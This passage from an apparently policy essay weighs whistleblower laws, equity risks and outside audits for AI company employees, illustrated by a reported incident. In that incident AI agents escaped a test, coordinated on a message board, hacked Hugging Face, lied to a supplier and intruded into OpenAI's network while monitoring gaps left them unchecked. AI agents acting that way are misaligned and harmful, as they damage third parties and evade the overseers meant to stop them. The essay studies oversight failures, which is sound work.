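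The protection is narrow in two ways. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer qualifies if she runs safety tests, but a colleague who maintains the servers may not, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

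Nothing the companies have published about the Hugging Face attack suggests harm on that scale. The engineer could argue that agents able to escape a test might one day cause it, but she would need a court to agree. She would have a stronger case under the other condition, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the company had promised in its framework to stop tests of this kind, she could report that it broke the promise.

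New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the state has opened registration for large developers, which will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents. The state's general labour law protects current and former employees and independent contractors from retaliation for reporting anything they reasonably believe to be unlawful or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no threshold of 50 casualties, so the engineer might be better protected in New York than under California's special AI law.

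In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has expressly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects employees, contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. Once an informant shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the employer has to prove that the report was not the reason. But the report must concern a breach of EU law. If the Act exempts testing before release, an engineer who reports an incident like OpenAI's may be describing something lawful. The directive would still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe it was a breach, but many people would hesitate to risk their jobs on that condition.

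The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, comes closest to her situation. As introduced, it covers employees and contractors who report a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI. An engineer might describe a decision to let such a test run in those terms. An employee who wins a case could get her job back, with double her lost pay.

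None of these measures pays an informant a share of a penalty. They are meant to leave her no worse off for reporting, and the bill would award double pay only to someone who had suffered retaliation. Protection alone may be enough to persuade someone with a strong conscience to report.

### When an award might be available

An employee of an AI company can already earn an SEC award, but only for reporting a breach of securities law. Suppose a company told investors that it monitored all its agents' tests, knowing that it did not. An employee who proved this could qualify, even if the company's shares did not trade on an exchange, provided the case met the SEC's $1 million threshold. A company that used a similar false promise to sell AI services to the US government might face a qui tam suit. In both cases the award is for exposing the company's false statements about its agents. An employee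 who reported only that an agent had hacked another firm, or lied to a motor supplier, would probably get nothing.

Employees can also stand to lose far more than a typical award, because AI companies pay much of their compensation in equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. In June 2024, The New York Times reported that the refusal had put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, most of what Kokotajlo owned. The $200,000 bounty in the purchasing example is less than an eighth of that amount.

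The table shows how large a penalty the authorities would have to collect before an informant's expected award reached $1.7 million.

| Informant's share | If an award is certain | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $17 million | $34 million | $170 million |
| 20% | $8.5 million | $17 million | $85 million |
| 30% | $5.7 million | $11.3 million | $56.7 million |

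These figures apply if the informant is certain to lose her equity. If she thinks the chance of losing it is 30 percent, every figure falls by 70 percent, and a $17 million penalty becomes $5.1 million. Some SEC cases are that large, but a marketplace that holds stakes of $1 million could not match them.

Banning companies from threatening to take back employees' equity is much cheaper than offering bounties large enough to outweigh the threat. After the dispute became public, OpenAI said that it would not take back equity that employees had already earned, and it released former employees from their promises not to criticise it. Kokotajlo kept his equity. The change did more to lower the cost of speaking than any bounty in the table could, and it cost the public nothing. But Kokotajlo's case was about the freedom to criticise, not a report of proven misconduct, so it is better evidence of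 what an AI company's employee may have at risk than of what would make one report.

Agreements of this kind can also block an award directly. In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's employment agreements, which they said required staff to give up their right to whistleblower payments. OpenAI replied that its policy safeguarded employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

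Even with such clauses gone, employees who own equity have the same reason to stay silent as those who hold stock options. If news of an incident lowered the value of a $1.7 million holding by 5 percent, its owner would lose $85,000 even if no one retaliated.

### Auditors who depend on an invitation

Outside auditors hold no equity and do not risk dismissal, but they need access to the evidence, and an operator can limit what they examine. In the METR and Redwood investigation, OpenAI set the period under review as June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards in May and the later intrusion into OpenAI's own network. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, none of which covered how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

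The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not run the unreleased model that had led the attack or search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask the company for data. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 extracts of the agents' reasoning verbatim. The investigators say that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, observed that OpenAI's own report also omitted the exact instructions it had given the agents.

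The first set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the intrusion, was much too small. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. The investigators then checked the collection by choosing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. They estimated from this that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. A marketplace's auditor could use the same method to test whether an operator has handed over complete logs, if the marketplace keeps its own copy of the messages to sample from.

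METR took no payment for the analysis, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It still needs companies to invite it back. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a report might discourage AI developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Few auditors are so open about this pressure, which the auditors in Gujarat also faced.

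New rules will soon make outside audits more common. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) adds that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. The companies will hire their auditors before those standards exist. If they also choose and pay the auditors without outside checks, they will repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

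An annual audit would have been too slow to catch the agents on OpenAI's message board, since only about six weeks passed between the first sighting and the attack. But an auditor could have found the reason nobody stopped them, a lasting gap in monitoring, by asking which tests the monitors covered. The auditor could also have checked how staff respond to alerts by planting a harmless imitation of the misconduct in a test, without warning, and timing how long it took someone to pause the run.
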